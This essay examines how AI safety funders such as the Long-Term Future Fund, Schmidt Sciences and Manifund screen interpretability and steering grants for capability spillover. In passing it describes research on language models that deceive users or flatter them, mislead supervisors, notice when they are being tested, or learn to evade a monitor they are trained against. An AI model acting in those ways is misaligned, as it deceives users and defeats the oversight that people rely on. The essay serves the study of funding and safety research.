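The benefit and the risk both came from reaching more people. Anyone could already read the method, so the grant mainly changed who would notice it. The researchers the fund hoped to attract to alignment were also the ones best able to use steering for other purposes. Restricting publication would have defeated the purpose of the grant, but the managers could still have asked how the method compared with ordinary prompting, to judge how much a company was likely to want it. The writeup does not mention such a comparison.

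The fund had already paid for steering research in March 2023, when it gave Turner and a team $115,411 to study how to change a network's behaviour from the inside. When Habryka explained Turner's larger grant, he called this work an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do much more of it. He did not mention spillover, although he was the manager who told the donor that he tried to counteract it in his own evaluations. He may well have considered it, since he complained that he had no room to explain his reasoning in full. His writeup and Zhang's cover closely related work, but only Zhang mentioned that it might advance capabilities.

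Smith's grants show how little an application can reveal. The stated purpose of the stipend was to build language model tools that would help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. Smith and colleagues later published research on sparse autoencoders, which address the problem that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations h as

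h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction chosen from a long list and almost all the numbers f are zero for any one input. Researchers can then try to work out what each of the few active directions stands for.

Hoagy Cunningham, the paper's first author, had received $20,000 for a project on preventing models from hiding information in representations that look interpretable. A reviewer who checked either application for spillover would have been assessing different research from the work in the paper. When a fund pays for a person's time, it can learn more by talking to them halfway through the grant than by asking a question on the application form.

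Zhang considered the work on sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful advances in interpretability in 2023, though a senior researcher objected that similar work from Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported, to continue their interpretability work. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about training grants, because the fund helped to supply an AI company with staff, but for research on understanding models. Neither the fund nor anyone else outside Anthropic was in a good position to know whether that research also improved the company's products.

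Some of the one-line descriptions reveal more than the long writeups. In 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis received $120,000 to find ways to make language models useful for alignment research "without advancing capabilities". In 2022, Quinn Dougherty received $9,000 for a workshop to criticise a new alignment research programme and assess its hazards. Neither grant was described as interpretability research. The descriptions suggest that some applicants raised the issue themselves, and that in Dougherty's case the fund paid for people to examine the danger before the research went ahead. The fund also gave $62,040 to Magdalena Wache, who later wrote the case study of how interpretability research contributed to H3.

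### Refusals and restrictions

Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), a list of anonymised rejections, contains the closest thing to a refusal over capabilities concerns. One application used many fashionable terms and had endorsements from people in the community. Zhang and colleagues read it carefully and discussed it, but could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research.

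This probably kept some safety funding from going to capabilities work. But the managers seem to have rejected the project because they saw no separate safety benefit, which is a different problem from a project that has a real safety benefit but also a harmful side effect. Open Philanthropy's demand for a convincing safety case would also have ruled out this application. Zhang changed details and merged some cases to protect applicants, and did not say whether this one involved interpretability.

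Zhang gave several reasons for keeping most rejections private. The managers' assessments could contain confidential information, and publishing criticism of an applicant could seem cruel or discourage other people from applying. Other funders might also give the fund's opinion too much weight. Secrecy makes spillover harder to prevent, because another funder may support the same project without knowing that anyone had objected. Zhang wrote that other grantmakers or private donors had later funded many of the projects on the list.

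If five funders consider a harmful project independently, and each has an 80% chance of recognising the harm, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The project therefore has about a 67% chance of being funded. Sharing the reason for the first refusal would help, but if the first funder was wrong about the danger, a good project might lose all five chances at once.

A commenter on the post thought funders worried too much about bad grants, and compared two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, so funding everything produces a net 600 units of good. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding everything produces a net 1,000 units of harm. The commenter believed the real world was more like the first set, where the best projects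 do much more good than the worst do harm. Careful screening would then be worth little if it also scared off the best project. Nobody knows which set interpretability resembles, partly because the fund did not track its worst grants.

The fund did become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the field's term for reverse engineering networks. Zhang and colleagues announced a higher bar for this work, saying that other funders and employers had become more interested in it and that they wanted to encourage different kinds of safety research. They called the change mild to moderate and remained optimistic about the field. The higher bar may have reduced spillover by reducing the number of grants, but they did not give that as a reason.

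Some restrictions could have remained secret, since about one grant in ten was anonymous. A few applicants asked for privacy because their research might give others dangerous information. The fund had no formal process for handling such information. One manager told applicants with serious concerns that the fund was probably a bad place to go, but that a manager might be able to direct them to someone at Open Philanthropy. An applicant with a risky interpretability result therefore had some reason not to describe it to the fund in full.

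Managers described another set of borderline cases in *The grant decision boundary* (2024), again with invented details. One $6,000 project would replace parts of a sparse autoencoder with short, readable Python programs. The applicant worked full-time in industry, knew how to train language models efficiently and would do the research at weekends. A reviewer concerned about spillover might ask what the applicant's employer would do with the results. In the published description, the managers did not mention this or say whether they approved the grant.

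### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

In December 2023, managers from the Long-Term Future Fund launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which supports only work on catastrophic risks from AI. Chan and Habryka were both on its team. The ARM Fund had made no grants of its own at first, so it listed past grants from the Long-Term Future Fund on its *Grants* page and promised a similar approach.

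The new fund published its approach to downside risks, which the old one apparently never had. In ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the managers said they try to reject grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". They were particularly concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare. They also worried about work that AI companies could use to make dangerous systems look safe. They contrasted their position with that of a venture capitalist, who can usually lose only the money invested.

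This is the closest the group came to publishing a screen for spillover. It is about harm from faster progress, whereas NSF's exclusion clause is about where a project's safety benefits come from. The managers did not say how likely or how large a harm had to be to count, and they gave no examples. A study like the one on induction heads would probably pass, since its effect on later architectures was hard to foresee and seems to have been small. A hundred such studies would probably pass too if the managers judged each one separately. The ARM Fund also tells donors that technical research can make future AI systems more interpretable and easier to steer, so the managers clearly did not mean to exclude interpretability or steering as a whole.

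Managers can act on their concerns through the fund's scoring system. A principal investigator assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then read the application and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A manager can use a negative score to mark a project as harmful.

Suppose the investigator gives a steering project +5 and a second manager gives it +4. The average is 4.5, and the grant passes easily. A third manager expects the method to improve commercial products and scores it −2. The average falls to about 2.3, below the lowest threshold, so the third manager's score blocks the grant. If that manager doesn't read the application, the project is funded. The result depends on which managers read the application, and an outsider who saw only the final score could not tell whether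 a project scored low because it seemed dangerous or because it seemed uninteresting.

### After the managers left

There seems to be no public account of how the Long-Term Future Fund's managers weighed spillover in their 2025 grants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained that it had relied on part-time managers because people who mostly do research or run organisations keep in touch with the subject. Parikh thought that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own. Part-time managers should also be better at spotting how others could use a result, but they are more likely to know the applicants, or to work in the same part of the field and share its assumptions. A commenter on the announcement expected many conflicts of interest for this reason, and thought them acceptable as long as the managers recognised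 them.

Parikh said the fund was closing because its managers had other work they considered more valuable and because unusual grants created legal difficulties for the charity that housed it. Parikh did not give spillover as a reason. Some of the managers planned to continue part-time through the ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. The platform's first round was due to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with the ARM Fund, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the funders.

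The platform uses the method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. An evaluator who fears spillover into capabilities can rank a project low, but a funder who trusts someone else may still fund it. The old fund's remaining applications went into the platform's pool if the applicants had agreed to share them, so several funders could consider a project that previously depended on one or two managers.

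The Long-Term Future Fund's successor works differently. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and aims to make quick grants, usually of less than $150,000, to people starting something new. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed spectacularly. The announcement includes no test for spillover and compares a grant's possible outcomes mainly by how much good it might do.

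Parikh did not want the new fund to use the old name, because he thought the old fund's record was mostly the work of particular people, whose judgement a new team could not inherit. The managers left few written records of how they weighed projects such as the steering papers, but Parikh will advise Lundin, who can ask him about their reasoning.

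## Schmidt Sciences: a narrow scope in place of a spillover test

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications on almost any subject and relied on its managers to notice the risks. Schmidt Sciences decides more in advance by limiting its calls to a narrow range of work. Its 2026 interpretability pilot excludes several kinds of research that could make models more capable, although the foundation did not give that as a reason. Another 2026 call explicitly bans capabilities work, but that call does not fund interpretability of individual models.

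### The interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, to university and nonprofit researchers anywhere in the world. It wanted methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and methods for steering models away from it. Applications closed on May 26, 2026, and the foundation told applicants that it might invest much more if it saw signs of progress.

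Schmidt Sciences counts a model as deceptive when its words or actions contradict what it internally represents as true or best. The funder's examples include stating known falsehoods, sounding too confident, leaving out relevant facts and agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Paying customers dislike most of these behaviors, so a successful project would probably also improve AI products.

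The definition does limit how much a model could improve. Suppose a model's activations contain the right answer to 70 questions out of 100, but it gives only 62 of them because it agrees with a mistaken user on the other eight. Perfect steering for honesty would raise its score to 70 but no higher, because its activations don't contain the other 30 answers. A better training method could raise the score past 70 by teaching the model some of those answers.

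Schmidt Sciences also wanted tools that outperform methods without access to the model's weights, and it was especially interested in steering that beats both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. As with the comparisons Open Philanthropy asked for, the projects that meet this requirement are also the most likely to be commercially useful. The foundation would also accept negative results showing that fine-tuning consistently works better. Such a result would help other funders judge how much spillover to expect from steering.

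Schmidt Sciences called training a model against a monitor's scores one promising method. A model trained this way may learn to evade the monitor, so Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model. Schmidt Sciences asked for steering without unintended consequences, which could cover the risk of evasion, but did not require any particular safeguard.

The foundation's staff and outside reviewers judged proposals on fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and cost effectiveness. None of these criteria concerns capability spillover, so any protection against it has to come mainly from the program's narrow scope. To do well on impact, a project must have the potential to materially advance interpretability or to change how people understand, measure or manage risks. This is an easier standard to meet than Open Philanthropy's, which requires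 a link to catastrophic risk, because advancing interpretability is enough by itself. A reviewer who followed the wording could give full marks to a discovery that helps the designers of new models as much as it helps auditors.

Schmidt Sciences has also described a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must use interpretability to find deceptive behaviours they don't know about in advance. This format suits a funder worried about spillover, since a blue team can't win by making a model perform better.

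### What the pilot excludes

Schmidt Sciences excluded work on interpretability methods with no clear application to deception. Its example was research on new training objectives for sparse autoencoders that doesn't test whether the objectives improve monitoring or steering. It also excluded work on other interpretability problems, including improving the accuracy or quality of a model's reasoning, distilling knowledge from models and eliciting capabilities, unless applicants explicitly evaluated the effect on monitoring, steering or assessing deceptive behaviour.

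Better reasoning and better elicitation are the most obvious ways for interpretability to strengthen a finished model. Open Philanthropy had invited work on elicitation a year earlier, so it might have welcomed a proposal that Schmidt Sciences would not consider. Distillation can mean training a small model to copy a large one, which would cut costs for any developer.

The scope also excludes a lot of basic research. A proposal like the induction heads study would not have qualified unless it included experiments on deception. A limit on subject matter works even when nobody can predict a result like H3, but it excludes studies of how models learn from context whether or not those studies would have helped anyone build a better architecture.

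The rest of the list suggests that Schmidt Sciences had other reasons for it. The foundation also excluded general-purpose auditing and adversarial robustness, which could help safety a lot and would seldom make a model more capable. A funder trying to limit spillover would have kept both. Schmidt Sciences told applicants that it planned to support some related topics through a larger call, so it was probably dividing subjects between programmes and keeping the pilot focused on one question. If the foundation widens the scope after a successful pilot, its staff will have no published reason to keep the exclusions that limit spillover.

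Applicants can also get around those exclusions easily. Suppose a group requests $800,000 to find the activations that help a model solve mathematical problems and strengthen them until the model's test score rises from 60% to 75%. Schmidt Sciences would exclude this proposal, so the group sets aside $20,000 of the budget to check whether the altered model lies less often. The proposal now assesses an effect on deceptive behaviour, though 97.5% of the money still pays for better mathematics. A reviewer could reject it for missing the agenda's intention, but the exception requires only that a proposal include such an assessment, whereas the National Science Foundation's clause depended on where most of a project's safety benefit came from.

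Even a project entirely about deception can produce findings with wider uses. To distinguish a lie from a mistake, researchers need to know whether the model has the correct fact and why it gave a different answer. Their findings might explain how models store facts and choose between them, which would also interest people who want to train models on less data.

A third part of the pilot, on applications, could still advance capabilities indirectly. Schmidt Sciences asked whether detection and steering could "unlock use cases of AI". It suggested more truthful models for teams of people and AI systems, decision support, and dashboards that show users how truthful a model is being. None of this has to make a model more capable, but it could let companies sell AI to hospitals or banks that don't yet trust it, and the income could pay for larger training runs. Zhang had the same worry about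 the Long-Term Future Fund's steering grant. A dashboard could also reduce sales if it showed customers that a model often misleads them.

### The larger call for trustworthy AI

Schmidt Sciences ran a second call at almost the same time, for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. It offered grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, and was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. Applicants had to do more to show that their work would make AI safer, because they needed a "plausible argument" that success would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI as well as advance the science. The foundation warned that proposals often fail because they don't state clearly what would happen if the project succeeded. An honest statement could include what AI companies would do with the results, but Schmidt Sciences did not ask for this.

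The programme's stated purpose is to help people understand, predict and control the risks of frontier systems "while enabling their trustworthy deployment", so wider use of AI is part of the goal. If a hospital adopted a more reliable model, a programme officer at Schmidt Sciences could count that as a success, while some managers at the Long-Term Future Fund would have worried that it added to demand for AI.

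Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), mentions capabilities many times, mostly as a source of danger or as something to measure. For example, the foundation wants to know how autonomy grows with a model's size and how people can supervise models that are better than they are at a task. One question close to spillover is whether a richer internal model of the world would make an AI system more robust or mainly better at getting round constraints. Grantees could study that question, but applicants did not have to answer it about their own projects.

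Other questions in the agenda could lead to better training methods. Schmidt Sciences wants to know how architecture, data, the order of training and scale determine what a model learns. It also asks whether models can learn from partial supervision of their reasoning in addition to their final answers. A model that writes ten steps to solve a problem may receive a single reward, for the answer. Feedback on three of those steps would give it more information from the same problem, and might make training more efficient. Any AI company would want more efficient training, even if it had no interest in supervising the reasoning.

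The foundation excluded near-term product engineering and capability evaluations with no clear link to safety. These limits keep out work that is close to being a product, but the ban on product engineering doesn't cover a general discovery about training. The foundation also excluded projects exclusively about interpretability and sent those applicants to the pilot. Interpretability could still be part of a broader project, since the agenda asks when changing a model's features or circuits works better than ordinary training. A team whose work had nothing to do with deception could therefore apply under this agenda if it had a wider safety aim, so the pilot's narrow scope doesn't apply to all the interpretability work that Schmidt Sciences funds.

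### Earlier exclusions

Schmidt Sciences set out the plans for its first safety programme in a draft agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024). The accompanying call doesn't seem to be publicly available. The agenda does not exclude work that advances capabilities, but it does exclude new methods for improving safety, including fine-tuning and "activation editing", a form of steering. The foundation wanted to develop sound tests first and expected such methods to become relevant in later stages.

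Two years later, steering was one of the two main aims of the interpretability pilot. The 2024 exclusion had blocked a likely route for spillover, but it was made for other reasons, and the foundation dropped it when its priorities changed.

The draft agenda also shows that Schmidt Sciences regarded wider use of AI as a benefit from the start. It planned to fund evaluations of weaknesses, such as poor accuracy and reliability, that were keeping language models from being "more deeply integrated into important industries like education and healthcare", but it excluded research on catastrophic risks, including models' ability to copy themselves or acquire resources. A funder worried mainly about AI becoming dangerously capable too soon would probably have chosen the opposite priorities.

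In 2025 Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 per project for research on models that improve their answers by using more computing power while they reason (Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025)). AI companies were already using this technique to make their models much better, yet the call has no rule about capability gains. Applicants could study the new risks or use the extra reasoning to make models safer. Reviewers considered how likely a project was to "truly move the needle in AI safety", and Schmidt Sciences excluded anything unrelated to technical safety. These criteria would keep out a project that only aimed to raise test scores, but they would be less help with one that teaches a model to check its own reasoning, because such checking catches wrong answers as well as unsafe plans.

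### An explicit ban in the multi-agent call

Schmidt Sciences did adopt a written exclusion for capabilities work in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals on groups of interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency, also funded the call, which closed in August 2026. It excludes work aimed primarily at making agents more capable, individually or together, without a clear safety motivation. It also excludes any project that mostly produces a better-performing system and treats safety as an afterthought, "regardless of framing".

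This wording would close the loophole in the interpretability pilot. It would exclude the mathematics project, because that project's main contribution is a higher test score and the $20,000 experiment on lying is an add-on. Reviewers would still have to decide how to treat projects where the performance gain is itself the safety gain, such as making an agent cooperate more reliably.

The wording would be much less effective at screening out discoveries that could advance capabilities. A study of induction heads would pass, no matter how useful it was to the designers of the H3 architecture, because it contributes an explanation rather than a system that performs better. The pilot's restriction to deception protects better against this kind of spillover.

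The ban doesn't apply to ordinary interpretability grants, because the funders also excluded interpretability of individual agents from the call. It is unclear which funders wanted the ban, but Schmidt Sciences manages the call, so its staff could reuse the wording in the next interpretability programme. The funders may have thought the ban more necessary for this call because agents that work together better are almost by definition more capable.

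Applicants also had to show "philanthropic fit", meaning a reason why companies are unlikely to solve the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes this criterion and also explains how Schmidt Sciences pays for research. Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, with later payments depending partly on progress. It could therefore stop funding a project that had started to produce risky results. It would have less control over existing results, because it typically leaves all intellectual property with the grantee. Each funder may add its own limits to an award, so Schmidt Sciences could ask for a delay before publication, but it has not published any such condition.

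### Awards so far

Schmidt Sciences expected to choose the pilot's grantees in summer 2026 but doesn't seem to have announced them. By the end of October, the news on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, included 28 new fellows in its AI2050 programme and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but no interpretability awards. Grants can take months to be reported. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), for example, reported a 2025 award in April 2026.

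That award gave Aylin Caliskan $300,000 to study when and why language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, partly to make their reasoning more accurate. The interpretability pilot's rules require a project to improve reasoning to assess deceptive behaviour too, but Caliskan's grant came from the Science of Trustworthy AI programme. In the same programme, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Andrew Ilyas will try to make models' written explanations match how they reach their answers (Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*). Such explanations would mainly help people who check models, though developers could also use them to find out why a model goes wrong.

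Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 47 safety projects by title, 20 of them on inference-time compute. Only one title mentions interpretability, and that project uses it to detect whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. This would make benchmark scores more reliable and is unlikely to make any model more capable. Some of the other projects may also examine models' internals, such as one on reasoning that a model does not write out.

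Projects outside interpretability seem closer to capabilities. One is called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", where "five nines" is an engineering term for 99.999%. An agent that failed only once in 100,000 tasks would be much safer than today's agents and far more valuable to the company selling it. Another project studies scaling laws for changes to pretraining and for safety. Titles are limited evidence about projects, but these two suggest that Schmidt Sciences did not reject proposals merely because companies would like the results.

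Some researchers have money from both Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Both funded Shi Feng to study how models learn to mislead their supervisors. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $820,000 to Feng's laboratory and $680,000 to a collaborator at Harvard. Both also support Thilo Hagendorff's work on deceptive agents and on models that notice when someone is testing them (University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026)). If a researcher has two funders, a refusal by one may shrink the project without stopping it, and each may assume that the other has checked for side effects.

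### Funding AI for science

Schmidt Sciences also pays researchers to make AI more useful to science. In 2026 it invited proposals for a pilot on whether AI can reliably predict the properties of materials and molecules, including the effects of defects and disorder. According to Oregon State University's *2026 AI for Actionable Matter Modelling RFP* (2026), compelling results could lead to a much larger investment over several years. The foundation made a similar offer in its interpretability pilot, but the goal of the materials pilot is to improve AI's performance.

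The Schmidts supported scientists' use of AI before they started their safety programme. Schmidt Futures, their earlier philanthropic venture, supported fellowships at Imperial College London for scientists who used AI in their research. Imperial's *AI in Science Remit* required AI to be so central to a proposal that the project would be severely compromised without it.

These grants probably do little to advance frontier AI directly, because a model that predicts the strength of an alloy is very different from a general system that might escape human control. But they show that Schmidt Sciences wants AI to become better at some things. That gives it less reason to treat every capability gain as a harm, and it may have deliberately left spillover out of its interpretability criteria for that reason.

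Schmidt Sciences argues that philanthropists should fund basic safety research because companies have weaker incentives to pay for it than for better products. This is a reason to avoid duplicating what companies do, and a foundation can accept it without believing that AI is advancing too fast.

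## Other funders: application questions, public debate and grant conditions

Schmidt Sciences published no question asking its interpretability applicants about side effects. Manifund, a platform where individual regrantors give out grants, included the question "How could this project be actively harmful?" on its 2023 application page. The answers were public, so outsiders can follow one interpretability proposal from the applicants' warning about capabilities to the money they received and what they did next. For the UK's Alignment Project and the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster, much less of the funders' reasoning is public.

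### How a Manifund grant works

Manifund gives each AI safety regrantor a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. Regrantors can approach people they want to fund or pick from proposals posted on the site. One regrantor's approval is enough to start a grant. At its launch, Manifund said that the regrantor writes an explanation of each grant, staff screen it, and most grants should take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By mid-2026 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

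Manifund set no particular standard for answers to the question about harm. It did not ask for a benchmark result or an estimate of how much a project might speed up AI, and each regrantor decided how to judge the answer. A regrantor who thinks a project is dangerous can say so under the proposal, but can't block it as a low score can at the ARM Fund. Other funders can read the objection, whereas they usually heard nothing when the Long-Term Future Fund turned a project down.

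Manifund seems to have changed the question since. A project writeup that the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch posted in 2026 has a heading about the most likely causes and outcomes "if this project fails". Spillover usually comes from research that succeeds, so an applicant whose method might make every language model cheaper to train could answer the newer question honestly without mentioning that possibility.

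### The proposal for developmental interpretability

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues asked for funding to spend six months testing a new approach called developmental interpretability. They wanted to study how a model's internal structures form during training, whereas most interpretability research examines models that are already trained. They believed that many of these structures form in phase transitions, short periods when a model's internal organisation changes. Induction heads, for example, had formed during such a period.

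The approach draws on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover neural networks. Roughly, the theory ranks the solutions a model could settle on by

F = nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is a solution's average error on them, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. The lowest F wins. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.30 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.25 and a λ of 60. With 1,000 examples the simple solution scores about 369 and the complex one about 664, so the simple one wins. With 20,000 examples the scores are about 6,099 and 5,594, and the complex one wins. The change comes at about 9,100 examples, and it is abrupt, because nothing halfway between the two solutions need ever be the best. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and the team still had to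 find out what role such transitions play in it.

If the idea works, people checking a model could look for the moment when it acquires a dangerous ability, instead of searching the finished network for it. A developer could use the same knowledge to find which data make a useful ability appear sooner. The team also planned to analyse the transition in which induction heads form. Research on induction heads had already contributed to capabilities work, because Fu and colleagues had used its findings to design H3.

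The applicants wrote on Manifund that their work, like other interpretability research, "could inadvertently accelerate capabilities". They thought the risk was quite low for the next year and were less confident about the longer term. For that reason they included a fellowship for someone to assess the capability risks, and listed a confidential assessment among the project's goals. They declined to describe specifically how they thought the research could help capabilities.

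The refusal was sensible, since a public list of ways to turn the theory into better training methods would have helped anyone who wanted to try them. But regrantors could see only that the applicants were worried about something, and had to take the size of the risk on trust unless they asked in private. Public questions about spillover will often have this problem, because the most informative answers are the ones applicants shouldn't post. Such questions work better for dangers that everyone already knows about, such as a steering method that might also improve a product.

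The assessment had two weaknesses. The team would be commissioning a study of its own research programme, so a fellow who found severe risks would have to tell their employers to hold back planned work. The applicants also didn't say what finding would lead them to delay a paper or drop a line of research. They said their output would be papers for conferences and journals, which developers could read, but most people who worry about spillover would not have access to the assessment.

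Paying for an assessment during the project has an advantage over requiring one beforehand. In 2023 nobody knew whether the research programme would work, so a detailed study of its dangers might have been wasted. Six months later the fellow would have had results to examine.

### What the regrantors wrote

The regrantors Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the project a total of $143,200. Abramovitch, who helps run a crypto trading fund, gave $10,000, and Kidd, co-director of the MATS training programme, gave $20,000. Both published their reasons at some length.

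Abramovitch liked having a range of approaches to interpretability, thought the researchers were good value and wanted to bring Murfet into the field. However, he wasn't equipped to judge singular learning theory, and he didn't know which direction the team would take if it succeeded. He thought the team hadn't worked that out yet either. His uncertainty about the team's direction comes close to the question of spillover, but he didn't connect it to capabilities.

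Kidd hoped the research would eventually help people predict, explain and steer dangerous abilities in AI systems. He had read several of the team's posts and watched its talks, but still felt he didn't fully understand the research direction. He also had doubts about Hoogland's youth, Murfet's short time in AI safety and whether the University of Melbourne would be a good home for the work. The team had told him it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, which was too little time for a proper outside review of the capability risks.

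Neither of them mentioned the applicants' warning or made the money depend on the assessment, so the question on the form had no visible effect on these two decisions. It may have affected the plan, if the applicants added the fellowship because they had to answer it, but a team this open about the risk might have added it anyway.

Abramovitch's other grants follow the same pattern. The table gives the reservations he published about five projects wholly or partly about interpretability.

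| Project | Amount | Abramovitch's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom's independent research | $25,000 | Bloom might get better mentorship in an existing team |
| Activation steering with a brain–computer interface | $15,000 | He couldn't judge the research; it was expensive; its leader might not be full-time |
| Scoping developmental interpretability | $10,000 | He couldn't judge the theory; no clear plan for what would follow success |
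| Apollo Research | $9,999 | High cost per person; unclear why larger funders hadn't paid for everything; nobody coordinating how much it should raise |
| Feature interactions found with sparse autoencoders | $8,500 | The researcher had no mentor |

The omission of spillover is more informative in Abramovitch's writeups than on Open Philanthropy's very short grant pages, because most of his writeups have a heading for the donor's main reservations, and he used it to admit some awkward things. He may still have considered spillover and judged it too small to list. His profile suggests a possible reason, since he thinks many people in effective altruism exaggerate downside risks and make too few bold grants as a result.

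Lisa Thiergart led the steering project that Abramovitch funded. The Long-Term Future Fund also supported steering research by Thiergart, though Zhang worried that better steering could make AI more profitable. Abramovitch called his grant a bet on the people more than on the project. The difference seems to lie in the grantmakers, since the researcher was the same and the technique was much the same.

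Abramovitch did raise the subject once, when guessing at other funders' motives. He couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't fully fund Apollo Research, and suggested that they might be "terrified of seeding another 'AI accelerator'" or might simply be saving their money. His guess is weak evidence about either funder. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, they had already put $2 million into Apollo, which seems unlikely if they had that fear.

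Kidd thinks about spillover more than his note on this project suggests. He looks for neglected work with a good trade-off between safety and capabilities, meaning research that may not be commercially useful soon. When he gave $15,000 to Catalyze, which planned to help people start AI safety organisations, he warned that it might help projects that mainly advance capabilities. He recommended that Catalyze weigh this risk when choosing participants and find an adviser experienced in judging safety research that has other uses. When he funded a weekend course in Australia, he said that some graduates might go into capabilities work and that the organiser should select for values as well as skill.

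In both of those cases the spillover would come through people, and the remedy is to choose them carefully. Kidd, who runs a training programme, knows how to do that. Judging whether a theory of phase transitions will help someone train a better model takes different expertise, which he and Abramovitch more or less said they lacked. Hubinger was better placed to judge, as an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, though a former mentor is also likely to think well of the work.

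Regrantors can attach requests to their money. Kidd part-funded a study of how much good AI safety organisations do, including some he was involved with. He asked its author to disclose more, by putting the key results in a public database so that others could spot any bias. In the developmental interpretability project, the closest thing to a limit on publication was the secrecy that the applicants imposed on themselves.

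### After the grant

The team announced a new organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023. Later that autumn, it received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*. Hoogland was fairly sure that Manifund's openness had helped, because other funders could see who was backing the research and why.

Public reasons for funding a project can mislead later funders as well as help them. A funder who reads several warm endorsements, including one from a respected alignment researcher, may assume that somebody has looked into the risks. In this case the applicants' warning was on the same page as the endorsements, so a careful reader could have followed it up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grant amounts but not its recommenders' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether any recommender followed up the warning.

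In Manifund's own 2025 review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson counts the project among its best. He credits the team with numerous papers, a first conference, and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks may well have reached safety researchers, but these three companies are also best able to use a theory of how abilities form during training. He doesn't mention the capability risk assessment. Its contents were supposed to be confidential, but the team could have announced that the assessment was finished without revealing them, and Richardson could have asked. About nine months after the grant, Murfet did publicly discuss whether the theory advances capabilities, in a section of the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

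Timaeus later asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply its methods to immediate safety problems, and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that, of the four projects it had proposed, the team never built the detector for hidden backdoors or did the study of jailbreaks that use many examples, though it studied related questions in a paper on elicitation. Ideas from a third project went into a UK AISI-funded paper that links a model's complexity to how far it can be compressed. Better elicitation helps evaluators, and a theory of compression may help people measure what a model has learned, but the same work could also help companies get stronger performance from finished models and make cheaper copies of them. A regrantor who had checked the original four projects for spillover would have missed both papers.

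In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if its $143,200 had been an investment in a start-up, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million (53 times as much), which is more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

This calculation is a reasonable measure of whether regrantors can spot promising teams early, but not of whether the grant made AI safer. A research group can raise a lot of money while its findings also speed up capabilities, and that speedup would not lower the result. Regrantors whose budgets depend on results like this have a strong reason to look for talent and very little reason to follow up on a risk assessment.

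### The Alignment Project

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project, Britain's largest programme of alignment grants, also went to Resolution. Hoogland names Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team among the founders, and says more of the team will follow. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and SafeAI among the project's partners.

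Interpretability was part of the programme from its launch in 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges, which are to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. A probe that detects deception would fit the first challenge, and research on how training gives a model its goals would fit the second. Both challenges concern a project's purpose, so a study with a good safety purpose would be in scope however useful it was to people designing new models.

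At the shortlisting stage, UK AISI assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. These criteria did not include spillover. Innovation and actionability may slightly favour it, because new results that people can act on often appeal to developers too.

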